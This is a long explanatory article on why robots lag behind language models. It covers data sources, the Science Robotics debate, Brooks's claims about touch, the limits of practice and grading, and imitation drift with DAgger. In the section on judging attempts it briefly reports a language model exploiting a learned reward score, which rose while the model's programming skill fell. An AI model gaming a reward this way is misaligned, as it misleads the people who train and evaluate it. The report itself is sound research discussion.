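Companies can collect training data without a robot by paying people to film themselves. In *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India...*, Hadid (2026) reports on this work across the country. In China, Rest of World interviewed Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour.

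The low wage understates the cost of the footage, though. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. That total of 600 to 800 yuan is well within the price range for teleoperation. Some buyers also specify the lighting, background and movements, and demand exclusive rights, so the seller can't spread the cost over several customers. Video of people does show a wider variety of homes and objects than a room full of robots can. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that using such recordings to prepare robots for any environment was "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

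The last source of data is robots already doing paid work. Customers cover the cost, and the robots handle real objects in real conditions. But a company has to build a robot worth buying before it can collect data this way. Most industrial robots are little help, because their work hardly varies and their owners save little of the data. Ambi's machines are more useful because each parcel is different, though the task and surroundings stay much the same.

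### The debate in Science Robotics

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six leading roboticists debated whether data will solve robotics, with Goldberg moderating. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the debate, appeared in *Science Robotics* that August. Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, explains that the organizers assigned three speakers to each side and asked them to argue an extreme position before moving toward their own views. All six favour some mixture of data and engineering, so the debate is more useful for its arguments than as a poll of expert opinion.

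Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that robots should learn from data. She said that equations describe simple, controlled tasks well, but nobody can write equations for folding laundry that cover every garment and every home. Her laboratory records volunteers as they cook, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, so that robots can also learn from rare mishaps that a programmer wouldn't think of.

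Her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. To support their case, Rus and Tedrake also pointed out that engineers built working ships and engines long before anyone fully understood them. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, on the same side, argued that roboticists have a lot of empirical work to do before they "can do science again", as Grassmann reports. He also said data gives a divided field a shared foundation, because groups with incompatible methods can all learn from the same recordings.

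On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL compared a robot to a student, who needs good examples more than additional ones. A model that has seen a hundred recordings of the same easy grasp learns almost nothing from nine hundred more. She considers scale alone wasteful because only new information helps. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said intelligence always combines data with prior assumptions, and the question is how much of each to use. She warned that systems without an explicit model may work for a while and then fail suddenly. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the expense of collecting data by hand, and to relying on methods that handle more than 99 percent of cases when failures in the rest could be catastrophic.

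Evidence from self-driving cars gives Park some support. *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) points out that self-driving companies have collected data for years on a scale far beyond anything in robotics, yet have no car that can drive itself everywhere in all conditions. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities, but people still guide them remotely when something unfamiliar happens.

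The laundry results support Rus's view. A year after the debate, Sunday's robot, which had learned from recordings, folded 99.1% of garments in unfamiliar rooms. But mistakes matter less in folding than in almost any other chore. The same success rate would be unacceptable for a robot carrying hot soup to an elderly person, an example Goldberg uses in the A3 interview. Park's objection therefore applies much more to some chores than to others.

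An audience member's question about training on simulated data showed that the debate's two categories overlap. Simulated data comes from equations that an engineer wrote, so a robot that learns from it depends on a model of physics as well as on data.

### Engineering as a way to start

Goldberg expects learning from data to win in the end, but he disagrees about how to get enough of it. He argues that companies should use conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well enough to sell, then let those robots collect data as they work.

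Goldberg uses "conventional engineering" to mean dividing a task into parts that people can understand and test separately. In a parcel sorter, for example, one program can choose where to grip, another can calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there, and a third can plan a path that avoids the walls of the bin. If the robot keeps hitting the bin, engineers can repair the third program without retraining the others. Goldberg would use learning for the parts that are hard to calculate, such as choosing a grip.

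Ambi shows how this can work. Its first machines learned to grasp mostly from simulation, and customers were willing to buy them once they could pick up more than 90% of parcels. The company had deployed over 80 sorting machines by January 2025. They had handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 200,000 hours of work, with more than a billion images. A model trained on part of this data made 16% less error in predicting whether a grasp would succeed than the model it replaced. Ambi also used the images to help develop a machine that stacks parcels. (The company's accounts differ on how much data it has used. The researchers say about 10%, Goldberg says 1%, and their count of 20 million images out of a billion would be 2%.)

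The early success with simulation complicates Goldberg's claim that it is unreliable for handling. Simulation probably worked because suction cups on parcels tolerate errors that fingers on a wine glass or a lace would not. That also limits how well Ambi's example applies to other tasks. Goldberg imagines robots moving gradually from warehouses to factories, then to hospitals and homes, with each job supplying data for the next. Sorting parcels leads naturally to stacking them, but it is hard to see which paying jobs would lead from there to tying shoes. Sunday has meanwhile put laundry robots in homes without following this progression.

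Forecasts for general-purpose robots vary accordingly. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem". Levine's median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Goldberg says in the A3 interview that he isn't sure humanoids will arrive even within ten years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years, partly because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data.

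Huang's company sells the chips that train robots, Levine's sells robot models, and Goldberg's sells the kind of machine he recommends building first. Sunday's home trial began about 18 months after Huang spoke, so his timing looks reasonable for one chore. A robot that runs a household would have to learn hundreds of chores, and the forecasts depend on how much learning one chore will help it learn the next.

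## The view that robots lack adequate hands and touch

More recordings will help a robot only if they capture what matters about a task and the robot's hands can carry it out. Rodney Brooks doubts both. He began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, and a company he later founded sold thousands of them, many to factories. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that the current generation of humanoids will never become good with their hands, however much investors spend on training them. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids will soon take over the work.

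### Brooks's argument

Speech recognition, image labelling and language models improved greatly once neural networks could learn them from examples. Robot companies hope to repeat this success by recording people doing chores and training a network on the recordings. Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers already knew how to capture the right signal.

Engineers spent much of the 20th century finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs, so that they could fit more telephone calls onto one wire. A typical speech program still uses their methods to prepare sound before any learning begins. It measures the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and works out how strong each band of frequencies is in each slice.

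Image recognition had a similar head start. The networks that transformed it after 2012 were built on the assumption that a cat looks the same in the corner of a picture as in the middle. Their designers took the idea from studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to store language, and a program divides the text into tokens before training.

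A telephone can carry a voice to another person's ear, but no device can record everything a fingertip feels while tying a bow and play it back on someone else's finger. Brooks therefore thinks that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data, because video leaves out the forces. When he wrote, the American company Figure planned to teach its humanoids from first-person video of people, and Tesla's workers were folding T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras.

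He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. Their policies turn sensor readings directly into movements, whereas he suggests that people often follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust their actions within each one.

Brooks's three examples are not enough to establish a rule, and two of them are weaker than they look. Image models have since done well without the built-in assumption about position by learning from much larger collections of pictures, though this offers little help to roboticists, who are short of data. Language models fit his argument even less well. Brooks acknowledges that nearly everyone expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well, and that the results astonished him. One reader of the essay asked whether enough video could make up for missing touch in the same way.

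Brooks points out that if a person can understand a compressed phone call, the signal must still contain everything needed to understand speech. By the same test, if a person can do a chore by sight alone, pictures contain enough information for that chore.

### Touch in the human hand

Corniani and Saal (2020) report in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* that about 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of one hand. These fibres are of four types.

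| Fibre type | Number in one hand | Per cm² at the fingertip | Per cm² in the palm | Main signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | 7,310 | 141 | 25 | Skin moving, as when contact begins or an object slips |
| Slowly adapting I | 4,250 | 70 | 10 | Steady pressure and edges |
| Slowly adapting II | 3,230 | 12 | 12 | Stretching of the skin |
| Fast-adapting II | 2,200 | 25 | 10 | Vibration |

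A fingertip therefore has about 250 fibres per square centimetre. If they were evenly spaced, they would be about two-thirds of a millimetre apart.

The hand has 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, which Brooks mistakenly gives as the number of receptors. Each fibre of the most common type connects to about 40 receptors, and the hand has more than 155,000 receptors of that kind alone. Muscles and tendons also signal stretch and tension, so a person can feel the weight of a saucepan even if the skin is numb.

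A robot may not need to match the full human sense of touch. Corniani and Saal estimate that people lose 5% to 8% of their touch fibres every decade after their twenties. At that rate, people in their seventies would have lost roughly a quarter to a third, yet many of them still tie their own shoes.

### What people can do with numb fingers

Brooks cites as evidence two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box and cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table. She eventually lights a match, but takes four times as long.

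That example involved one person doing one task, and larger experiments found milder effects. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) numbed the thumb and first two fingers of 11 people, who had to move metal pegs 6 millimetres wide into holes 6.5 millimetres wide. The volunteers took longer than before and pressed with different forces, but they could still do the task.

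The volunteers partly compensated with sight. In the first of two experiments, with five people, their gaze was normally about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand as they placed the pegs. When the hand was numb, the lead shrank to 73 milliseconds. They also watched the numb hand more closely, even when it was empty. Injections of salt water had little effect on another group, so the loss of feeling, rather than the injection itself, caused these changes.

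*Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* (Carteron, McPartlan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people moved a full martini glass by its stem. With three digits numb, they spilled an average of 83 grams of water over three attempts, compared with 52 grams normally. They were slower on the first attempt but about as fast as usual after that. Everyone did the normal session first, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the numbness.

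Numbness also weakened people's grip. The maximum force of their five-finger grip fell by 48% when the thumb, index and middle fingers were numb, and by 35% when the thumb, ring and little fingers were. Even the fingers that still had feeling pressed less hard.

Long practice does not fully make up for a missing sense of touch. Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (*Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, 2019) studied three people who had permanently lost feeling throughout the arm, and all three reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she handles things very differently from other people, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and find the right object without looking.

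These findings support a more limited claim than his. People without feeling in their fingertips can do precise work if they can see it, but they are slower and less gentle. The comparison with robots is imperfect. The volunteers could still feel their muscles and had spent a lifetime learning with touch, which helped them, but they had little time to get used to numb fingers, whereas a robot can learn without touch from the start.

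### Friction, slip and small errors

A grip holds an object up by friction. If a finger presses on a surface with force *N*, friction can support a load of up to *μN*, where *μ* is a number that depends on the two surfaces. When two fingers hold an object of weight *W* from opposite sides, each must press with a force of at least

*N* = *W* ÷ 2*μ*

The full martini glass weighed 436 grams, or about 4.3 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each side of the grip must press with at least 4.3 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 8.6 newtons. A grip of 5 newtons would hold the dry glass but drop the wet one, and the two glasses may look almost the same to a camera.

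People usually grip only 10% to 20% harder than necessary, according to *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*. For the dry glass, that would be about 4.7 to 5.1 newtons. Gripping harder tires the hand, can crush a fragile object, and makes the object hard to turn between the fingers. This small margin is safe because people can feel a slip coming through their skin. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, a study of 16 people, found that parts of the fingertip compress slightly before an object slips. A camera can usually detect a slip only after the object has started to move.

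A robot without touch can compensate by squeezing hard, which works for a towel but not for a ripe strawberry. Squeezing hard also fails for a shoelace, which at some steps has to slide through the grip without slipping out.

Small errors of position also matter when a robot has to make contact. When one of Ung's pegs is centred over its hole, the gap is a quarter of a millimetre on each side, so an error of one millimetre leaves the peg standing on the rim. A person can feel the peg catch and slide it around until it drops in. The fabric of a T-shirt lying flat is less than a millimetre thick, so a gripper that stops a millimetre too high misses it, and one that goes a millimetre too low pushes into the table.

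How hard it pushes depends on how the arm is controlled. Many robot arms are position-controlled, which means that the motors try to reach a commanded position and push harder the further away they are. The arm then behaves like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance from the commanded position

If an arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and its program mistakenly sends the gripper one millimetre below the tabletop, the gripper presses on the table with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. A five-millimetre error produces 100 newtons. With a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the same five-millimetre error would produce only 2.5 newtons.

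A stiff arm keeps the tool on its path when a robot welds a car frame, but when the arm touches an object, its stiffness turns a small positioning error into a large force. Engineers can make the arm give way, measure the force at the wrist, or fit soft fingertips. But a softer arm sags more under a load and reaches less accurately.

The same spring effect means that recordings of a remotely controlled robot contain some information about force, even without touch sensors. Suppose an operator tells a gripper to close to 10 millimetres around a rope 15 millimetres thick. The rope stops the gripper early, and the 5-millimetre gap between the commanded and actual widths determines how hard it squeezes. A policy trained to copy the command will learn to squeeze too. Video of a person's hand contains no such command, so Brooks's objection applies much more strongly to video than to recordings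 of remotely controlled robots.

### Grippers and robot hands

The usual robot hand is still the parallel gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. It has one independent movement, while a human hand has 27, according to *Bioengineered Interfaces for Peripheral Nerve Sensory Restoration*, or about 20 without the wrist. The extra movements let a person steady a half knot with a spare finger.

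An ordinary gripper also has almost no sense of touch. It can measure how far open it is and estimate roughly how hard it is squeezing from the current in its motor, but it has no equivalent of the thousands of touch fibres in a human hand.

The gripper's advantages are strength and durability. It needs only one motor and a few moving parts, while a hand with jointed fingers must fit many small motors or cables into little space. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of parallel gripper. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, but he gives no figures for force or working life, so it is hard to tell how far jointed hands fall short.

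Brooks doubts that robot hardware will get cheaper the way computer chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors, but a robot must stay strong enough to lift a full saucepan. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his guess that the price of such machines might eventually fall to a quarter of today's. This may be too pessimistic, since the research arms that Paxton priced have already fallen to about a quarter of their earlier price. However, two of the four arms in his kit are only there for the operator to move.

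Some robot hands are physically unable to do certain chores. One of Holson's hardest chores was to turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up. Physical Intelligence did not attempt it in December 2025 because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that training could not fix. The robot did learn an easier chore in the same category, turning a sock inside out, from about eight hours of recordings.

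The gripper could not peel an orange either. The robot managed it with a metal tool, but using the tool broke Holson's rules. Holson had set one top-level chore in each of five categories, and the company failed to complete only the shirt and the orange. It blamed the hardware for both, but its remedies were modest and did not require anything like a human hand. It planned to fix the sleeve problem in its next version of the hardware, and a simple tool was enough for the orange.

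### Can better control make up for simple hands?

Remote operation helps separate the limits of a robot's hands from the limits of its control, because a person takes over the control while the hands stay the same. Google DeepMind's operators tied thousands of bows with two-finger grippers while feeling little or nothing of what the grippers touched, so the hardware can tie a bow. The policy trained on their recordings often failed, especially from untidy starting positions, but better control could probably prevent many of those failures without new hands.

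By the telephone test, this suggests that pictures contain enough information to tie a bow, at least for someone who already knows how laces behave. Brooks could reply that the operators had handled laces all their lives and may have used knowledge gained through touch to interpret what they saw. It is also hard to tell from published demonstrations how often operators failed, and researchers naturally choose tasks that operators can do.

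People struggle with some jobs when they can't feel what a gripper is doing. In *An exploration of grip force regulation with a low-impedance myoelectric prosthesis*, volunteers controlled an artificial gripper with signals from their muscles. The object slipped in at least 19% of trials. Slips were almost 1.5 times as likely without force feedback as with it, though the difference could be due to chance. The volunteers had little training with the gripper, so poor control probably caused some of the slips.

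Cameras can partly make up for a missing sense of touch. Cloth wrinkles where a gripper pinches it, a lace straightens as it tightens, and a held object may tilt as it starts to slip. A camera on the wrist gets a closer view of these signs. Cameras help less with hard objects, since a steel mug looks the same whether the gripper squeezes it with 5 newtons or 50.

Brooks quotes Holson's explanation of why folding suits robots that rely on sight. Folding towels and T-shirts takes little force, the gripper only has to open and close, and an operator can see whether it is holding the cloth. Holson estimated from videos that robots were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding. Sunday's graders tolerated even larger misalignments, so its robot's success at folding is weak evidence that robots can fasten buttons or thread needles without touch.

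Brooks's position is less absolute than his title suggests. In replies to readers, he says he objects to training with ordinary colour cameras alone, and he does not rule out other sensors. He insists that some of them must be in the robot's skin, because sensors in the motors are too far from the contact. He also praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's. The robot hand records what it touches, and the wearer feels resistance at the finger joints.

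### Brooks's forecast

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Earlier that year, he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He repeated this in January 2026 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept an older forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

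Brooks's forecast about profit may fail first. CATL says its humanoids already plug in battery connectors, and if they save the company money, he is already wrong about at least one repetitive factory job. His comparison with human hands seems more likely to hold, but no one can measure whether a robot's hand is "pathetic". He also expects people to stretch the word "humanoid" to cover robots with wheels, two-finger grippers or suction cups, so people could disagree about which robots count.

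Brooks has reviewed his predictions every year since 2018 and considers them slightly too optimistic overall, though he grades them himself. In a September 2025 essay, he cited Holson's chores as things any eight-year-old can do but robots with human-like hands cannot. Progress on them was faster than the essay might have led readers to expect. By December, Physical Intelligence's robots had used simple grippers to turn a key in a lock, go through a self-closing door and wash a greasy pan, though they still failed in about half of their attempts.

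## The view that robots lack fast, exact feedback

A robot that fails at a chore half the time is little use in a home, but a language model with the same failure rate on hard problems can still be very useful, because retrying takes very little time or computation and a program can discard the failures.

In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a general version of this argument. He says AI can learn a task very well if it can practise it, which requires a way to start again, many attempts, and an automatic score for each one. He names mathematics and code as examples and doesn't discuss robots. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, apply much the same idea to robotics. They suspect that the missing piece is a repeatable loop in which a system resets the scene, runs a policy, checks the result and improves the policy. *RL-100* (2025) notes that a robot also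 has to stay safe while it practises, which is hardly a concern when a model is writing proofs.

### The cost of an attempt

At the median speed of Sunday's robot, 133 seconds a fold, one robot working day and night would make

86,400 seconds ÷ 133 seconds ≈ 650 attempts a day

A million attempts would take about 4.2 years, even if each began the moment the last one ended.

The same robot would need 22 years to make as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training, which was 5.3 million. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the whole run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, so the model made more than seven attempts a second. The team estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, which is about 4 cents an attempt. To match that price per attempt, a shirt-folding robot would have to cost about a dollar an hour to run, including repairs and supervision.

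About 1,000 robots folding without a break could match DeepSeek's pace. Such a fleet would be expensive but not impossible, and a robot might not need millions of attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a much smaller run, in which a language model practised writing programs that a proof checker could verify. The run used about 200,000 checks, and one robot could make that many folds in about ten months.

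Engineers can also shorten each attempt. Xiao and colleagues' system returns the robot to the point just before the hardest step, such as pushing a pin into a hole, so it doesn't spend time on the easy parts. This is less helpful for the last fold of a shirt, because something has to make the earlier folds before each attempt.

### Judging an attempt

People have usually judged whether a robot's attempt succeeded. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thorough test of one robot model, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. That is about two and a half minutes of work per attempt, including resetting the scene.

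A camera and a vision model can now do much of the work of judging whether a robot has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues collected about 1,000 images of successes and failures for each task, which took less than ten minutes. They used the images to fine-tune a vision-language model to answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?" With automatic resets, their robots could make about 500 attempts in 24 hours and needed only three human interventions. One of the five tasks involved cloth.

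Other graders need even less preparation. *RARM* (2026) describes one that judges a robot's progress by comparing camera images with a single demonstration. In Xiao and colleagues' system, AI coding agents write the graders. The grader for a zip tie uses two camera views to check, in under 150 milliseconds, whether the strap has gone through the head. The grader for a pin also uses the gripper's height and an estimate of force.

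A camera could probably grade folding, since an edge two inches out of line is easy to see. To check a bow, the robot might have to tug on the laces, which would make each attempt take longer.

Small grading errors matter more as a robot improves. The system in *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored long tasks correctly in 90% of episodes. Suppose a grader for folding also judged 90% of good folds and 90% of bad folds correctly, and the robot succeeded in 99.1% of its attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the grader would catch 81 of the 90 failures, but it would also reject 991 good folds. Only about one in 13 rejected folds would be a real failure.

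Random errors like these average out over enough attempts, but robots get too few attempts. Consistent errors are worse because a model can learn to exploit them. For example, when DeepSeek's researchers trained a language model with a learned score for helpfulness, the score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems.

NVIDIA's olympiad system learned from another model's inexact grades, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much time such grading adds. It compares two training runs on the same 5,000 mathematics problems and the same computer. The run with an automatic answer check took 2.6 hours, and the run with a learned judge took 3.0 hours. Each run included about 61,000 attempts, and one laundry-folding robot would need about three months to make that many. The speed of generating text therefore seems to be a bigger advantage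 than the exactness of the checking.

### Putting everything back

Some objects are much easier to reset than others. A robot can crumple a shirt again by picking it up and dropping it, but a robot learning to cut zip ties needs a new tie for every attempt.

Researchers can sometimes avoid separate resets by pairing tasks that undo each other. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small arm with one policy for putting a cube in a tray and another for taking it out. In its first ten-minute session, the arm succeeded in six of 11 attempts. Failed attempts took up 56% of the policies' running time, partly because a failing policy could continue until a 48-second limit, while successes took 18 to 40 seconds. The arm sometimes knocked the cube out of reach, and a person had to put it back.

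This problem can stop learning altogether. *CRONOS* (2026), a set of tests for robots that learn with few resets, describes objects gradually spreading out until the robot can no longer reach them. Every attempt then earns a reward of zero, so the robot has no successes to learn from. When the researchers allowed more resets, only the methods that always reset a hopeless scene kept improving.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested a simulated arm that had to move objects to targets on a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, an arm that practised without resets pushed more objects off, until it was almost always stuck. With a shelf added just below the edge, objects left the table just as often, but the arm could reach them and undo its mistakes, so it never got permanently stuck and could keep learning.

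Long chores are especially hard to reset because they can go wrong in many ways. If a robot has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close it, a failure might leave the lemon on the table, on the floor or in an open drawer. Jiang and colleagues' system uses a language model to plan the reset from a small set of skills, such as opening the drawer or returning the lemon to its plate. The system has to track the whole attempt because a camera can't see inside a closed drawer.

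The system restored the scene in 76% of episodes, compared with 52% for a method that learned one reset policy per task. It also cut the operator's time by 72% compared with resetting everything by hand. These gains are useful, but almost a quarter of the resets still failed.

### One run against many attempts

Suppose a language model solves a certain problem in 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is right is

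1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

On average, 14 of the 20 attempts fail. If a checker can pick out a correct one, the user never has to see them.

A robot's owner has to live with every attempt. At Sunday's success rate of 99.1% per garment, the chance of getting through a load of 30 without a failure is

0.991³⁰ ≈ 76%

To finish 99.9% of loads without a failure, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.997% of garments, or fail with about one in 30,000. So a model whose attempts are usually wrong can give a correct final answer more reliably than a robot that almost always succeeds with a garment can finish a load of laundry.

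Both calculations assume failures are independent. In practice, a model will fail some problems in all 20 attempts. Some garments will also be harder than others, so failures may be concentrated in a few loads, leaving more of the other loads with none.

A more serious objection is that robots can often try again too, since a badly folded shirt can be refolded. If the robot noticed every failure and had the same 99.1% chance on a second try, it would complete 99.8% of loads. But Sunday's robot already retries and corrects itself during an attempt. The seven failures in its test remained after those corrections, so another try might not have fixed them.

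Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm put a cube in a tray in 28 of 47 attempts overall, and in eight of the 13 attempts that immediately followed a failure. Both rates are about 60%, so a failure did not seem to make the next attempt less likely to succeed. They also tested a rule that called for human help after two failures in a row, and it saved no robot time. The samples are small and the task is very simple, but the results suggest that retrying is often sensible.

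Retries can also make a robot look more precise than it is. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins, but they allow up to eight retries. With eight independent retries, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of its tries would also reach 99%. The researchers point out that their robot's tries are not independent, because it can see what went wrong and adjust. They argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is fair for pins, but less reassuring when a robot could drop a glass, or tie a bow that comes undone after it leaves.

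### Why copied behaviour drifts

Retrying works only if the robot can recover from a mistake. A policy trained to copy people may be unable to, because skilled demonstrators rarely get into the situations that its mistakes create.

Telrandhe and Sharma saw a simple version of this. Their policy for placing the cube worked the first time they ran it on its own but failed all five times when they ran it repeatedly. Each new attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, whereas every demonstration had begun from the same home position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts fixed the problem.

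The same thing can happen gradually within one attempt. A gripper grasps a sleeve slightly too close to the edge, so the next fold is crooked, and the cloth soon has a shape that no demonstrator produced. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a study of a robot model for folding clothes, describes how small errors in grasping and alignment build up this way.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this drift can do. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the demonstrator would reach, the policy makes a mistake with average probability *ε* per step. Compared with the demonstrator,

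expected extra cost ≤ *T*²*ε*

The square appears because a longer task has both more steps at which the policy can make its first mistake and more steps left for that mistake to affect. There are *T* chances of a mistake, each with probability about *ε*, and each mistake can affect up to *T* steps. Multiplying the three gives *T*²*ε*.

For example, suppose a task has 100 steps and the policy makes a mistake 0.1% of the time. The expected extra loss is at most 100² × 0.001, or 10. Doubling the length of the task raises this limit to 40. For comparison, a policy that plans one second of movement at a time would make 133 plans during a 133-second fold.

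The formula gives an upper limit, and in many tasks the total error is lower. But researchers have constructed tasks in which it does grow with the square of the length, so no better guarantee is possible for this kind of copying without further assumptions.

### Learning from corrections

Later in 2010, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

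1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into, including those caused by its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

The policy therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. With enough rounds and data, the limit becomes

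expected extra cost ≤ *uTε* + a constant

Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policies actually reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 3 and *ε* is again 0.1%, the first term is 0.3 for a task of 100 steps and 0.6 for one of 200, so doubling the length now only doubles the term.

This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover quickly. Straightening a twisted sleeve may take only a few extra steps, so *u* is small. If the robot drops the lace behind a cupboard, the mistake may spoil every remaining step. Then *u* is about as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of the length. DAgger can therefore teach a robot to recover only from mistakes that someone knows how to undo.

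Asking an expert to label every situation would be tedious, so robotics teams often collect corrections only when the robot makes a mistake. In *DeMaVLA*, a person watches the robot fold clothes, takes control when something goes wrong, and shows it how to recover. The recordings therefore concentrate on the robot's real weaknesses, but making them takes a person's time. *FoldNet++* avoids some of this work by generating demonstrations in simulation. Its program deliberately adds errors so that a gripper sometimes misses the cloth, then generates a demonstration of grasping it again. A policy trained on these examples learns to retry failed grasps.

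### Does text drift less than movement?

Language models also learn by copying during pretraining, and they build on their own output, so a mistake early in a proof can lead to others. There are theoretical reasons to think this drift is a smaller problem for text.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying can do better than the squared limit without any corrections. The result uses logarithmic loss, which developers also use to pretrain language models. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and one policy covers every step, the copy's shortfall from the expert's performance need grow only in proportion to the task's length.

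That analysis assumes the policy learns to match the expert's choices exactly most of the time. This makes sense for tokens, since a model either picks the same one or doesn't. A robot's movements vary continuously, so a copied movement almost always differs at least slightly from the original. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system tends to settle down on its own. With discrete choices such as tokens, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the squared limit.

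The proof describes the worst case and covers only fairly simple policies, so it doesn't mean that every robot will drift this badly. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion reduced the drift, and carrying out several planned movements before looking again reduced it further. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, whose movements are continuous, and found that longer walks did not make its copying worse.

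*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in a stable system, planning even fairly short sequences of actions can make errors die away instead of exploding. This benefit may not come from making fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that made a new decision at every step, but based it on an earlier observation, performed about as well as policies that planned whole sequences.

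A likely reason is that a small error has less chance to feed straight into the next decision.

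## Can recordings of people make up for missing robot data?

Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate compares the text used to train language models with recordings from robots. It leaves out nearly everything people do with their hands, because hardly anyone records it in a form that a robot can use. Several companies are now trying to make such recordings.

If recordings of people can teach robots skills that carry over to new homes and tasks, fixing the shortage of data is mostly a matter of organizing and paying for collection. Brooks expects the recordings to fall short for fine work because they leave out what the fingers feel. Drift is another reason for doubt, since a person folding a shirt never shows how to recover from a robot's mistakes. Most leading developers are betting on some kind of broad pretraining. Epoch AI notes that their methods differ, but that they all assume broad pretraining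 produces better robots than training from scratch on each task.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

Training a policy requires examples that show what the robot would see and how it should move next, but an ordinary video of a person shows neither.

One solution is to give the person a gripper to hold. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one called UMI, a pair of hand-held pincers that tracks its own movement. A robot arm with similar pincers can then follow the same path. The recordings contain only grasps that two flat jaws like the robot's can make, but holding the device makes it hard for the person to work naturally.

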